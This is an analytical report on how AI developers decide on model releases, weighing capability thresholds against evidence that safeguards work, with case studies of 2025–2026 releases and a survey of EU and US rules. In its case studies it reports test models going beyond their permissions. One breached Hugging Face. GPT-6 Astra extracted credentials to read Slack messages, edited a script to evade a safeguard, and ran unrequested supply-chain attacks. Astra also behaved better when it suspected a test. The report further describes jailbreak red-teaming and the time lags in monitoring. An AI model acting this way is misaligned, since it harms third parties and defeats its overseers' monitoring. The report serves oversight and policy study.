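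In one place OpenAI lists a capability finding among its safeguards. To show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm, the company may argue that the model cannot carry out the necessary tasks on its own. The column for safeguards supporting this claim reads "not applicable", because the evidence comes from a capability evaluation. The argument is reasonable while the model lacks the ability, but OpenAI could lose this protection with a more capable successor even if it kept every classifier and monitor unchanged.

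### The new OpenAI framework

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company needed a broader approach that extends beyond the current framework and combines safeguards during training and after release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the existing framework dated from 2023. That could mislead, because the version in force was from April 2025 and had already abandoned the 2023 release rule.

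OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version of its Preparedness Framework by 1 December 2026. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI said it expected to update it before any of its models reached "Critical", the framework's highest capability level. But on 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated a model as Critical for the first time and linked to the April 2025 version as the basis. OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May, but that document explains how its practices fit legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach.

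In November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and was evaluating whether its combined protections were sufficient for each model's capabilities and access. Assessing the protections together is better than measuring each one against its own threshold. But the announcement does not specify what a safety case has to show, so outsiders have no published standard to check one against.

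In November, OpenAI proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, which would keep the two judgements separate. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The company called perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ.

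Perplexity would make different companies' models easier to compare, but it measures general ability. If one developer left virology papers out of its training data and another did not, their models could have nearly the same perplexity and very different knowledge of viruses. Developers would still need biological tests to learn which model needed biological safeguards.

### Anthropic's move from standards to arguments

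Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, required a model that crossed a capability threshold to meet a fixed safeguard standard before release. Anthropic documented the two judgements separately, and OpenAI acknowledges that its own pair of reports parallels Anthropic's.

The deployment standard included red-teaming to show that attackers with realistic resources were highly unlikely to be able to consistently extract seriously dangerous help. Anthropic therefore had to produce some evidence of how well its safeguards worked, rather than just install a classifier.

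With a fixed standard, a company knows what to build before the model is finished, and outsiders have something definite to check. But the company has to write the standard before it knows what the model can do or how people will attack it. A company that has not yet written the standard, as Anthropic had not for CBRN-4 in 2025, has a reason to avoid finding that a model has crossed the threshold, so a rule about safeguards can influence the judgement about capability.

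Since version 3.0, Anthropic has used Risk Reports to make its case for how much risk its models pose. For weapons misuse, versions 3.0 to 3.4 refer to a "strong argument" that users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This is closer to a sufficiency claim than the old standard was, because it concerns how access to the model would change what people do. A company could not meet it just by showing that it had installed the right safeguards.

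The new wording is also harder to enforce, because reasonable people can disagree about whether an argument is "strong" or an increase in risk is "significant". Publishing the argument partly makes up for this, because it gives critics more to examine than a bare statement that a model meets a safeguard standard. For example, METR's review of an earlier risk report identified a specific flaw in Anthropic's staff survey.

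Anthropic promises more concretely in its plan that its classifiers will be "at least as robust as" the first ones it introduced. Outsiders could test that promise more easily than a claim about catastrophe, but it sets a minimum for the safeguard without limiting the harm that remains.

### xAI's answer rate and Meta's outcomes

xAI's 2025 framework has the clearest number of any discussed here. As described earlier, the company aims for its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. xAI can check this often and cheaply, and an outside tester with the same questions could repeat the measurement.

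A model could meet this target either because it has little knowledge of biology or because it refuses to answer. If a jailbreak got past the safeguards, an attacker would gain very little in the first case but a great deal in the second.

The choice of questions matters too. In SecureBio's tests, xAI's Grok 4.20 answered about a fifth of the dangerous prompts in May 2026 and almost a third in July. SecureBio wrote its own questions, so these results do not show that xAI missed its target of 1 in 20, but they suggest that the target means little unless readers know which questions it is measured on.

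In its 2025 framework, Meta began with catastrophic outcomes, worked out scenarios that could lead to them, and asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of those scenarios. It rated the risk as moderate, high or critical. Meta could not release a model rated high until safeguards had brought the risk down to moderate.

Starting from outcomes keeps Meta's attention on harm and lets the rating depend on how it plans to release the model, which matters because Meta has often published model weights. But Meta uses the same scale before and after adding safeguards, so a moderate rating could describe either a weak model or a dangerous one with strong safeguards. Readers need to know which, for the same reason as with xAI's answer rate.

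The word "uniquely" also makes the rating depend on what other companies have released. If a rival publishes a model that gives attackers the same help, Meta's model no longer uniquely enables the scenario, even though Meta's model hasn't changed. OpenAI, which drew partly on Meta's framework when choosing which risks to track, instead asks whether people could already cause the harm with existing tools, and gives the tools of 2021 as an example. A baseline fixed at that date does not move when a competitor releases a new model.

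### Prescribing a measure instead of an effect

Across these frameworks, companies use four kinds of evidence in place of the judgement they need to make. They prescribe a safeguard and assume it works, assume that matching a rival's safeguards is enough, test a model with its safeguards in place to learn what it can do, or treat a model as safe because it falls below their capability thresholds. Each can be reasonable in some circumstances.

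Prescribing a measure is reasonable when the developer already knows what it does. A building code can require fire doors without requiring each builder to prove that they slow fires, because engineers have tested such doors many times. AI developers have much less experience with their safeguards, and both the models and the attackers keep changing.

A developer that promises, as Anthropic has, classifiers "at least as robust" as its first ones can keep that promise while a more capable model adds more risk. Suppose 100 people a year attempt a biological attack, 10% of them get past Alder's classifier, and full help from Alder raises each person's chance of success by 0.02 percentage points. Releasing Alder then adds 0.2 points to the yearly risk of an attack. If a later model has an equally robust classifier, 10% still get through, but if its full help raises each person's chance of success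 by 0.1 points, the added risk is 1.0 point, five times as high.

OpenAI makes a similar assumption when it expects most releases to need few safeguards or safeguard tests beyond those used for earlier releases. Reusing safeguards saves work and can preserve well-tested protections, but the company still has to check that they work on the new model, particularly if that model is better at evading monitoring.

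OpenAI's rule for Critical models requires the company to halt development until it has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Read alone, this clause would allow work to resume once OpenAI had written those safeguards down. But another clause requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, so OpenAI must also judge whether the safeguards work.

The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August 2026 is another prescribed measure. For models at least as capable as its model Sol, OpenAI requires it during all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations using tools. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging concerning activity. If the alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another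 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

If both steps take the full time, an hour passes before anyone stops the model. That might be quick enough to interrupt a long attack but too slow to prevent the theft of a password. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models do. That is a serious commitment, but neither the computing power nor the response time measures how much harm the monitoring prevents.

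### Matching a rival's protections

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all written clauses that let them take account of rivals, but on different terms.

| Framework | What a rival's model allows | Conditions attached |
|---|---|---|
| Google, version 3.1 | Counting other public models when judging misuse risk; accepting security that matches that of comparable models | No duty to announce that it has done so |
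| OpenAI, version 2 | Lowering required safeguards if a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable ones | No meaningful rise in overall risk; public acknowledgement; safeguards still more protective than the rival's |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Lowering required safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones | Acknowledging the overall risk and pressing the US government to regulate |

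The developers reason that one company's safeguards do less good when attackers can turn to another company. OpenAI notes that its safeguards would reduce risk less if a rival released a model without safeguards. Google argues that its recommended security levels will be effective only if the whole industry adopts them, and that stronger security would otherwise have limited social value.

OpenAI's conditions are the strictest of the three, but they may constrain OpenAI less than they appear to. If a rival's model has no safeguards, almost any safeguard would meet the condition of being more protective. The main constraint is then that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, and the rival's release makes that condition easier to meet too. In the earlier example, releasing Alder without safeguards added 2.0 points to the yearly risk when no similar model existed, but only 0.2 points once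 the rival had published one.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers "the baseline risk from other deployments" when it makes ordinary judgements about whether safeguards are sufficient. The three conditions in the table apply when OpenAI lowers the level of safeguards it requires. They do not explicitly apply when the group judges existing safeguards sufficient partly because other companies' models are dangerous. OpenAI could therefore give weight to a rival's release without announcing that it had done so.

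Google's security clause is easier to question because it allows a comparison between Alder and a model that attackers do not yet have. Guarding Alder's weights does little to keep its capabilities from attackers if a rival has published the weights of an equally capable model. But if the rival has only protected its weights poorly, attackers may still fail to steal them.

Suppose a group of thieves has a 30% chance of stealing the rival's weights, and that its attempts on the two models are independent. If Alder's security only matches the rival's, the group also has a 30% chance of stealing Alder's weights, and a 51% chance of getting at least one model. If Alder's developer uses stronger security that cuts the chance of stealing Alder's weights to 5%, the chance of getting at least one model falls to about 34%. The stronger security prevents about a third of the successful thefts, even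 though the rival's security hasn't changed.

Google lists rivals' models among the factors for judging misuse risk, but not among those for deciding whether to release models that could automate AI research or escape human control. A company cannot excuse a model that might undermine human oversight by pointing out that a competitor's model might do the same. However, the clause on matching security still applies to models with these capabilities.

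Williams and colleagues object that such clauses let the least responsible company set the standard. The objection applies most strongly to Google's version because Google does not promise to stay ahead of the rival. A fair clause would at least distinguish a published model from a badly guarded one and require the company to announce when it had relied on the comparison. OpenAI nearly meets the second requirement, but only when it formally lowers its safeguards.

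### Scoring the protected model

OpenAI's 2023 rule and xAI's target both rely on testing a model with its safeguards on. Such tests usually use plainly worded questions, but an attacker who is refused will try something else.

Suppose Alder correctly answers 80% of a set of dangerous virology questions when its safeguards are off. Its developer is choosing between two packages:

| | Package A | Package B |
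|---|---|---|
| Share of plain questions refused | 95% | 80% |
| Score with safeguards on | 4% | 16% |
| Time an expert needs to get past the safeguards | Ten minutes | More than a month |

The scores are based on the assumption that Alder is equally accurate on whichever questions it still answers. Package B has a higher post-mitigation score because it lets through some questions whose answers are in textbooks, but it is much harder to defeat. A company that used that score to decide on release would prefer Package A. Attackers could then recover, in ten minutes, most of the capability that the tests had found with safeguards off.

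A score with safeguards on would be even more misleading as evidence of capability. A developer that saw only the 4% might conclude that Alder was a weak model and stop worrying about theft of its weights. OpenAI now avoids that mistake by testing a version with negligible refusals. It may also retrain a model during testing if it plans to publish the weights, since anyone who downloads them could do the same.

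Safeguards that change the model's knowledge are an exception. OpenAI's list of possible safeguards includes filtering training data and "unlearning", which tries to erase specific knowledge from a trained model. Re-running the capability tests is a sensible way to check these safeguards, because the knowledge may be gone. Testers should also try to restore it with further training, as the UK AI Security Institute did in its study of protein models.

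### Treating a model below the threshold as safe

Google accepts any model below its thresholds on the grounds that such a model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to serious harm. OpenAI follows a similar rule. If a model fails to reach the passing scores on the company's automated tests, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model has not reached High or Critical capability and recommend no further action.

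This saves effort on the models that need it least, and a company could not reasonably write a safety case for every minor update. The approach works if the thresholds cover all the serious ways a model could cause harm and the company is confident in its finding that a model is below them. Neither framework states how confident the company has to be. In the earlier worked example, expected harm without safeguards was 1,000 if Alder had crossed its threshold. A developer that was 90% sure Alder was below the threshold would still face a 10% chance of that harm, or an expected harm of 100, which is more than the 60 it would tolerate.

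Google has several protections against this kind of error. Its alert thresholds are meant to warn it before a model reaches a critical capability level, and the tracked capability levels it added in version 3.1 cover significant harms that fall short of severe ones. But it has tracked levels only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for misalignment. A model just below Google's cyberattack threshold has no lower level to reach, so the framework treats it as acceptable. (Google's other safety policies still apply to it.)

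Google may also respond to an alert by updating the alert threshold itself, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and that the risks remain acceptable. This makes sense if the original threshold was too cautious, but it also lets the company respond to a warning by changing what counts as one. Google would need to explain each change for outsiders to tell whether the original threshold really was too cautious.

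An incident at OpenAI shows what can happen when a company relies on a mistaken estimate of a model's capability to decide where to apply a safeguard. During testing in July 2026, one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

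OpenAI says it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, such as training its most advanced models and using them internally, and had not monitored every test in which a model could use tools. This decision concerned monitoring, not release, so the incident does not show that a model below a release threshold caused harm after launch. But OpenAI had used a forecast of the model's abilities to decide that it could do without a safeguard, and a company does the same when it releases a model without further protection because the model is below every threshold.

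OpenAI's new monitoring rule covers far more of its work, but it still applies only once a model reaches a certain level of capability. If OpenAI believes a model is less capable than Sol, the rule does not require monitoring during training or testing, so the company again depends on its capability estimate being right.

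## How were the two judgements made in recent releases?

Companies describe how they plan to make release decisions in their safety frameworks, and explain the decisions they actually made in the documents published with a model. Anthropic and OpenAI have published enough about several recent releases for outsiders to work out, at least roughly, which of the two judgements decided each one.

### Claude Opus 4: stronger safeguards without a finding

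Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards than it had required for any earlier model, although it had not found that Opus 4 needed them. It designed these safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. Earlier models had met only ASL-2, which Anthropic says includes training a model to refuse dangerous questions about weapons and protecting its weights against opportunistic thieves.

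Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 for any model that had reached the relevant capability threshold, and for any model that the company had not yet established was far enough below it. Opus 4 was in the second group. The evidence, including the acquisition trial described earlier, was worrying but inconclusive.

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4, but under ASL-2. It applied the same policy to both models, so the difference in safeguards came from its assessment of each model's abilities. Anthropic therefore chose the safeguards for Opus 4 based on the threshold judgement, even though it had left that judgement open.

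Anthropic still had to show that its safeguards met the ASL-3 standard. It planned to use classifiers that block dangerous exchanges as they happen, along with more powerful ones that look for jailbreaks afterwards. It was most concerned about universal jailbreaks. This focus assumes that an attacker needs many good answers, and that one leaked answer therefore does much less damage than a method for getting hundreds. Anthropic also exempted some users from the classifiers, so customers were already getting the same model with different safeguards.

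According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began to implement the standard when its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet require it. This preparation let it take the cautious step of switching the safeguards on for a later model that might not need them, with little extra burden.

For the risk that a model might cause a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions, a capability finding made an assessment of safeguards unnecessary. Anthropic's *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines this risk for Opus 4. Anthropic had already determined that the model was below the AI research threshold at which its policy would require such a report, so it described the report as "not currently load-bearing". It finalised the report in October 2025, five months after releasing the model, as practice for more capable models.

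### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model with two levels of safeguards

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it describes as the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had extra safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer and went first to selected partners through the Project Glasswing programme, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article.

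Whatever Anthropic learned about the model's abilities with safeguards off applied to both versions. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. But it also judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, its capability threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. (A lower threshold, CB-1, covers known ones.)

Anthropic treated alignment in the same way. It measured a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, similar to that of the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, and inferred that Fable 5 would show a similar level because it was the same model as Mythos 5.

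Evidence about safeguards does not carry over between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the same way. Almost anyone could subscribe to Fable 5, so Anthropic's sufficiency claim for it depends on how well the safeguards stop malicious subscribers. The claim for Mythos 5 depends more on whether Anthropic chose trustworthy partners and whether those partners keep their accounts secure. A jailbreak that beat Fable 5's classifiers every time would undermine the claim for Fable 5 but barely affect the one for Mythos 5. A stolen partner login would mainly undermine the claim for Mythos 5.

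Fable 5's safeguards often switch users to another model instead of refusing their requests. The blogger thezvi complains in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sends users to Opus 4.8. Customers must also let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, which presumably helps it investigate misuse.

Handing a question to an older model annoys a legitimate biologist less than a refusal does, but it can leave more risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that full help from Fable 5 raises an attacker's chance of success by 0.02 percentage points and full help from Opus 4.8 raises it by 0.005 points. If the classifier catches 90% of attackers and their questions are refused, the average increase across all attackers is 0.002 points. If those questions go to Opus 4.8 instead and it helps fully, the average is 0.0065 points, more than three times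 as much.

In practice, Opus 4.8 also refuses most dangerous questions when people ask them plainly. But Anthropic has to know what Opus 4.8 can do, and how well it refuses, before it can claim that Fable 5's safeguards are sufficient. That claim therefore includes a forecast of Opus 4.8's capabilities.

Anthropic also changed the safeguard that limits Fable 5's help with developing frontier AI models, revising the description two days after publishing the system card. The new version hands the user to an Opus model, as the other safeguards do. Retesting the underlying model's abilities would not have shown whether this change made the release safer.

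On 12 June, Anthropic suspended access to both versions after a US export-control directive, despite Fable 5's extra safeguards, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*.

On 1 September Anthropic released the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, in the same way. Anthropic reports that the new model is better at coding and scientific reasoning, and that Fable 5.1 has additional safeguards to stop it from performing certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. Because the new model was more capable, Anthropic could not assume its June conclusions still held.

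### Claude Opus 5.5: above one threshold and below another

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 to the public in September 2026 after judging that it had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Mythos 5 is also below CB-2, but Anthropic limited it to selected partners, so the biological thresholds cannot explain the difference in access. Cyber ability may be part of the reason, as it was when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview.

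SecureBio's tests showed that the safeguards on Opus 5.5 also changed after its release. Anthropic needed evidence that its looser classifiers still stopped attackers, but it did not need a new capability finding to loosen them.

### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached Critical, the highest level of cyber capability in its framework. It had rated the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High.

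The announcement affected OpenAI's internal work long before any customer could use the model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also introduced monitoring for risky actions wherever Astra worked as an agent, including in training.

A model reaches the Critical level if it meets either of two conditions:

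- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached this level. The automated tests alone would not have been convincing. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model may have seen some of these flaws in training. In one task Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra did far better than Sol on it and also found two previously unknown flaws.

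OpenAI's security experts then gave Astra real targets in a laboratory. They supplied a goal, source code and ordinary research tools, but were not allowed to suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had broken out of a browser's protections and run its own code on the computer. The experts found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual defences, so they asked for an attack on the official release, which took Astra another 12 hours. Astra also turned an ordinary user's access to a well-defended operating system into full control in less than 12 hours.

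Developers have much stronger evidence for cyber capability than for biological capability, because an expert can safely run an exploit on a test computer and see whether it works. OpenAI could therefore move from being unable to rule out the cyber capability to finding that a model had it, while the biological findings on ChatGPT agent and Claude Opus 4 remained precautionary.

The finding still required judgement. In tests that the security company Irregular ran for OpenAI, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI describes in detail its own experts' successes against one browser and one operating system, and a sceptic could ask whether these amount to "many" critical systems. Despite this doubt, OpenAI reached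 the conclusion that obliged it to do more work, which makes the finding more credible.

Astra's biology results show how safeguards can distort a capability test. Astra scored 63% on 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, below OpenAI's indicative threshold of 80%. But it had refused many of the questions, or answered them only partly, for safety reasons. When OpenAI counted those responses as correct, the score rose to 90%.

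These percentages imply that Astra answered 38 questions correctly and held back on another 16. SecureBio, which also tested the model, excludes refused questions from its scores, which would give Astra 38 out of 44, or 86%. Both corrections put Astra above the threshold, while the raw score would have put it below. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution and found that it had not reached Critical.

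### OpenAI's argument that Astra's safeguards were sufficient

OpenAI announced on the same day that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. It began the rollout two days later. The capability finding had become more alarming during August, yet OpenAI went from holding the model back to releasing it, so the decision must have depended on the claim that the safeguards were sufficient.

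OpenAI based the claim on two ways Astra could cause severe cyber harm. A malicious person could use it for an attack, or the model could take harmful, unauthorised action itself.

**Malicious users.** Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber requests disguised as jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. The comparison somewhat favors Astra because automated attackers wrote the prompts to defeat earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI ran this test without its classifiers, so the result measures only one layer of protection.

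OpenAI tested its safeguards together by trying to break them. One part of the automated testing used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on a single A100 chip. Jailbreaks that OpenAI already knew about produced no qualifying exploits on ExploitBench. A search for new jailbreaks found methods that elicited help with exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four outside companies found no jailbreak that both got past OpenAI's rules and left Astra able to do the forbidden work.

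The outside companies' result is encouraging, but it would support a firmer conclusion if OpenAI had published how many people tried and for how long. OpenAI's own testers had a better chance of finding weaknesses because they could see the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard rules, which the outsiders could not.

OpenAI also limited access. At first only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, and OpenAI planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for vetted defenders. The share of tasks that each model completed depended heavily on which version people used:

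| Task | Sol, standard | Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to demonstrate a flaw | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating attacks to test defences | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Astra is the more capable model, but its standard version completed slightly fewer of these tasks than Sol's. Like Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two versions of Astra need separate sufficiency claims. OpenAI designed these tests to check whether defenders could do useful work, so the low figures for the standard version only reflect how it handles undisguised requests.

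OpenAI's tests for unauthorised actions drew on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks with a tempting shortcut, which was to attack surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Sol tried the shortcut in 56% of tests and Astra never did.

In the simulated coding work described earlier, Astra had 34 of the more serious flags and Sol had 73. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes some of the 34 cases. In one, Astra extracted a service's credentials and used them to read Slack messages. In another, it changed a script to get around a safeguard. Socket also reports that Astra looked for credentials more often than Sol did, despite having fewer flags overall.

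Astra's 34 flags came from 54,218 tasks, a rate of about 1 in 1,600. At that rate, ten million tasks would produce about 6,300 flags. Nobody knows whether the rate would hold for customers, because their work differs from OpenAI's.

OpenAI added a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. The monitor runs alongside the model, so a harmful action can finish before the monitor intervenes, and it cannot automatically pause some requests made through OpenAI's API. Astra is also harder to monitor than Sol. The argument therefore depends heavily on the model already being well aligned, and OpenAI acknowledges that such safeguards "cannot replace good alignment".

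After testing its safeguards retrospectively, OpenAI also claimed that those on its released products in July would have prevented the Hugging Face incident if they had been in place. Whether a safeguard would have prevented an incident is the right kind of question to ask, but a retrospective test cannot easily show what agents would have tried next if the safeguard had blocked their first approach.

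OpenAI's leaders made the final decision that the safeguards were sufficient, drawing on a confidential report that outsiders can read only in summary. On 9 September, six days after the rollout began, OpenAI revised the system card to emphasise that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not show that Astra is reliable in other settings.

### What the UK tests with classifiers off can show

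On 28 September the UK AI Security Institute reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people will install. A pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, completed an unrequested attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, September 2026).

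These tests mainly inform the judgement about capability thresholds, because they show what the model can do without the full set of safeguards. They support OpenAI's finding that Astra is exceptionally good at hacking.

The tests also bear on part of the sufficiency claim, because the model attacked out-of-bounds targets without being asked, and OpenAI relies mainly on alignment to prevent that. They therefore show a weakness in that layer of protection, but they do not measure how often the released product would complete such an attack. For Astra to complete attacks only as often as Sol did without classifiers, its remaining safeguards would have to stop about 78% of the attacks it would otherwise complete. OpenAI's monitor might stop far more or far fewer than that, which cannot be determined from a test with the classifiers off.

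The harder problem is that the two sets of results point in opposite directions. OpenAI found that Astra was far less likely than Sol to attack something it shouldn't, and the institute found that it was more likely to. There are several possible explanations:

- Astra may complete more attacks because it is more capable. If both models had attempted one in 40% of runs, the institute's figures would mean that Astra succeeded in 73% of its attempts and Sol in 16%.
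- Training may have taught Astra to avoid the kind of shortcut in OpenAI's test without teaching it to respect limits in general.
- Astra may behave better when it suspects a test. In OpenAI's simulation of coding work, its reasoning showed signs of this in 8.8% of tasks, compared with 2.6% for Sol.

OpenAI could distinguish the first explanation from the others by reporting attempted as well as completed attacks in both kinds of test. Whichever explanation is right, the UK result weakens the argument that Astra is safe because it is better aligned, so how well the other safeguards work matters more.

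During a routine cyber evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack. It stressed that the models it tested were not commercially available in that configuration, and that it had no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. The incident is therefore evidence about the model as tested and the institute's test environment, but only indirectly about the versions that customers use.

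### GPT-6.1 Astra and the smaller GPT-6 models

OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October 2026. Reuters attributes the decision to tests in which the model sometimes did things its instructions did not permit (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra, which reached the highest cyber level in its framework, and the reported reason for its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was not that the model had crossed a new capability threshold. OpenAI's claim that its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra were sufficient relied on tests showing that the model respected limits, and GPT-6.1 Astra did worse on this point. OpenAI could in principle have compensated with more monitoring, but it would then have depended on a layer it regards as a backup.

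GPT-6 Astra's history broadly fits the stage-by-stage reviews that OpenAI described in November 2026 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. In August OpenAI paused work that lacked adequate controls. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, after setting new security requirements, and it required Astra models to pass alignment evaluations before staff could use them widely as coding agents. The capability was much the same each time, but the safeguards had to address different risks, because isolating a training run from the internet does not stop a customer from misusing the released model.

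A company's description of its own reviews is weak evidence that they work. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because the company gave up a planned flagship release after an unfavourable result. That decision does not show how many marginal results OpenAI has accepted elsewhere.

The decision was simpler for OpenAI's smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, released on 22 September. OpenAI rated both High in biology and cybersecurity and used the same safeguards as for the corresponding GPT-5.6 models. It skipped the tests for Critical biological capability on Luna because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all the easier tests. The capability ratings largely settled the safeguards judgement, since they placed the new models in a category for which OpenAI already had safeguards. OpenAI also ran new jailbreak tests on both models, and they resisted jailbreaks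 much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The cases compared

| Release | Threshold determination | Main support for the safeguards | Decision | Judgement that carried it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic had not determined whether the model needed ASL-3 | Classifiers aimed at universal jailbreaks | Release under ASL-3 | Threshold, left open and treated as crossed |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | Shared with the matching Mythos model; version 5 below CB-2 | Extra limits on biology and cyber tasks; in version 5, handover to an older model | General release | Sufficiency |
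| Claude Mythos 5 and 5.1 | Shared with the matching Fable model; version 5 below CB-2 | For version 5, access for selected partners | Release with fewer safeguards | Sufficiency |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | CB-1 reached, CB-2 not reached | Classifiers, later loosened for harmless questions | General release | Both: CB-1 called for safeguards, and release depended on them |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cyber, High in biology | Jailbreak and alignment tests, monitoring, limits on advanced cyber work | Phased release | Sufficiency |
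| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | High in cyber and biology | Safeguards reused from GPT-5.6, with new jailbreak tests | General release | Threshold |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No new finding reported as the reason | Tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Release shelved | Sufficiency |

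## Do laws ask for a capability finding, proof that safeguards work, or both?

In all the releases above, the company decided what counted as sufficient, and the main laws on frontier AI mostly leave that choice to the company. The European Union expects developers to judge both a model's capabilities and its safeguards, and to give evidence for each judgement. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish how they make these judgements and then to do what they published.

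| Rules | Capability thresholds | Adequacy of safeguards | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Developer must set measurable tiers and test against them | Developer must test safeguards and justify the remaining risk, against its own limit | EU AI Office and, usually, external evaluators |
| California, SB 53 | Developer must publish its approach and follow it | Same | Attorney general |
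| New York, RAISE Act | Same, "in detail" | Same | State financial regulator and attorney general |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | Same | Attorney general and, from 2028, a yearly independent audit |

### The EU's tiers and acceptance determination

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, says this currently means models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models, including with adversarial tests, and to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, but it does not specify how much risk may remain.

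The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code on severe risks, requires developers to define risk tiers "in terms of model capabilities". The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond what the model can do. These tiers are in effect capability thresholds, and the Code requires them for four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and large-scale manipulation.

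The developer then decides whether the model's risks are acceptable, a step called the acceptance determination. It may release the model only if they are. Otherwise it must add safeguards, or restrict or withhold the model, and then repeat the assessment.

The Code partly blurs the two judgements, because the tiers also serve as criteria for accepting risk. A developer could propose to accept any model below its top tier, even one that could still do a lot of harm. The developer would have to justify that rule to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models. But the Code sets no limit on the risk itself, so the developer both chooses the limit and writes the justification.

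METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, places a model in its cyber tier when the model succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median expert eight hours. The template then requires the developer to check customers' identities before giving them the model's advanced hacking abilities, and to monitor for misuse. METR notes that the Code prescribes neither the tiers nor these safeguards, and that the safeguards "may not actually be sufficient for their risk tier".

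### Safety margins

A developer must also leave a safety margin in case the model becomes more capable after testing, the tests missed some of its ability, or people get around the safeguards.

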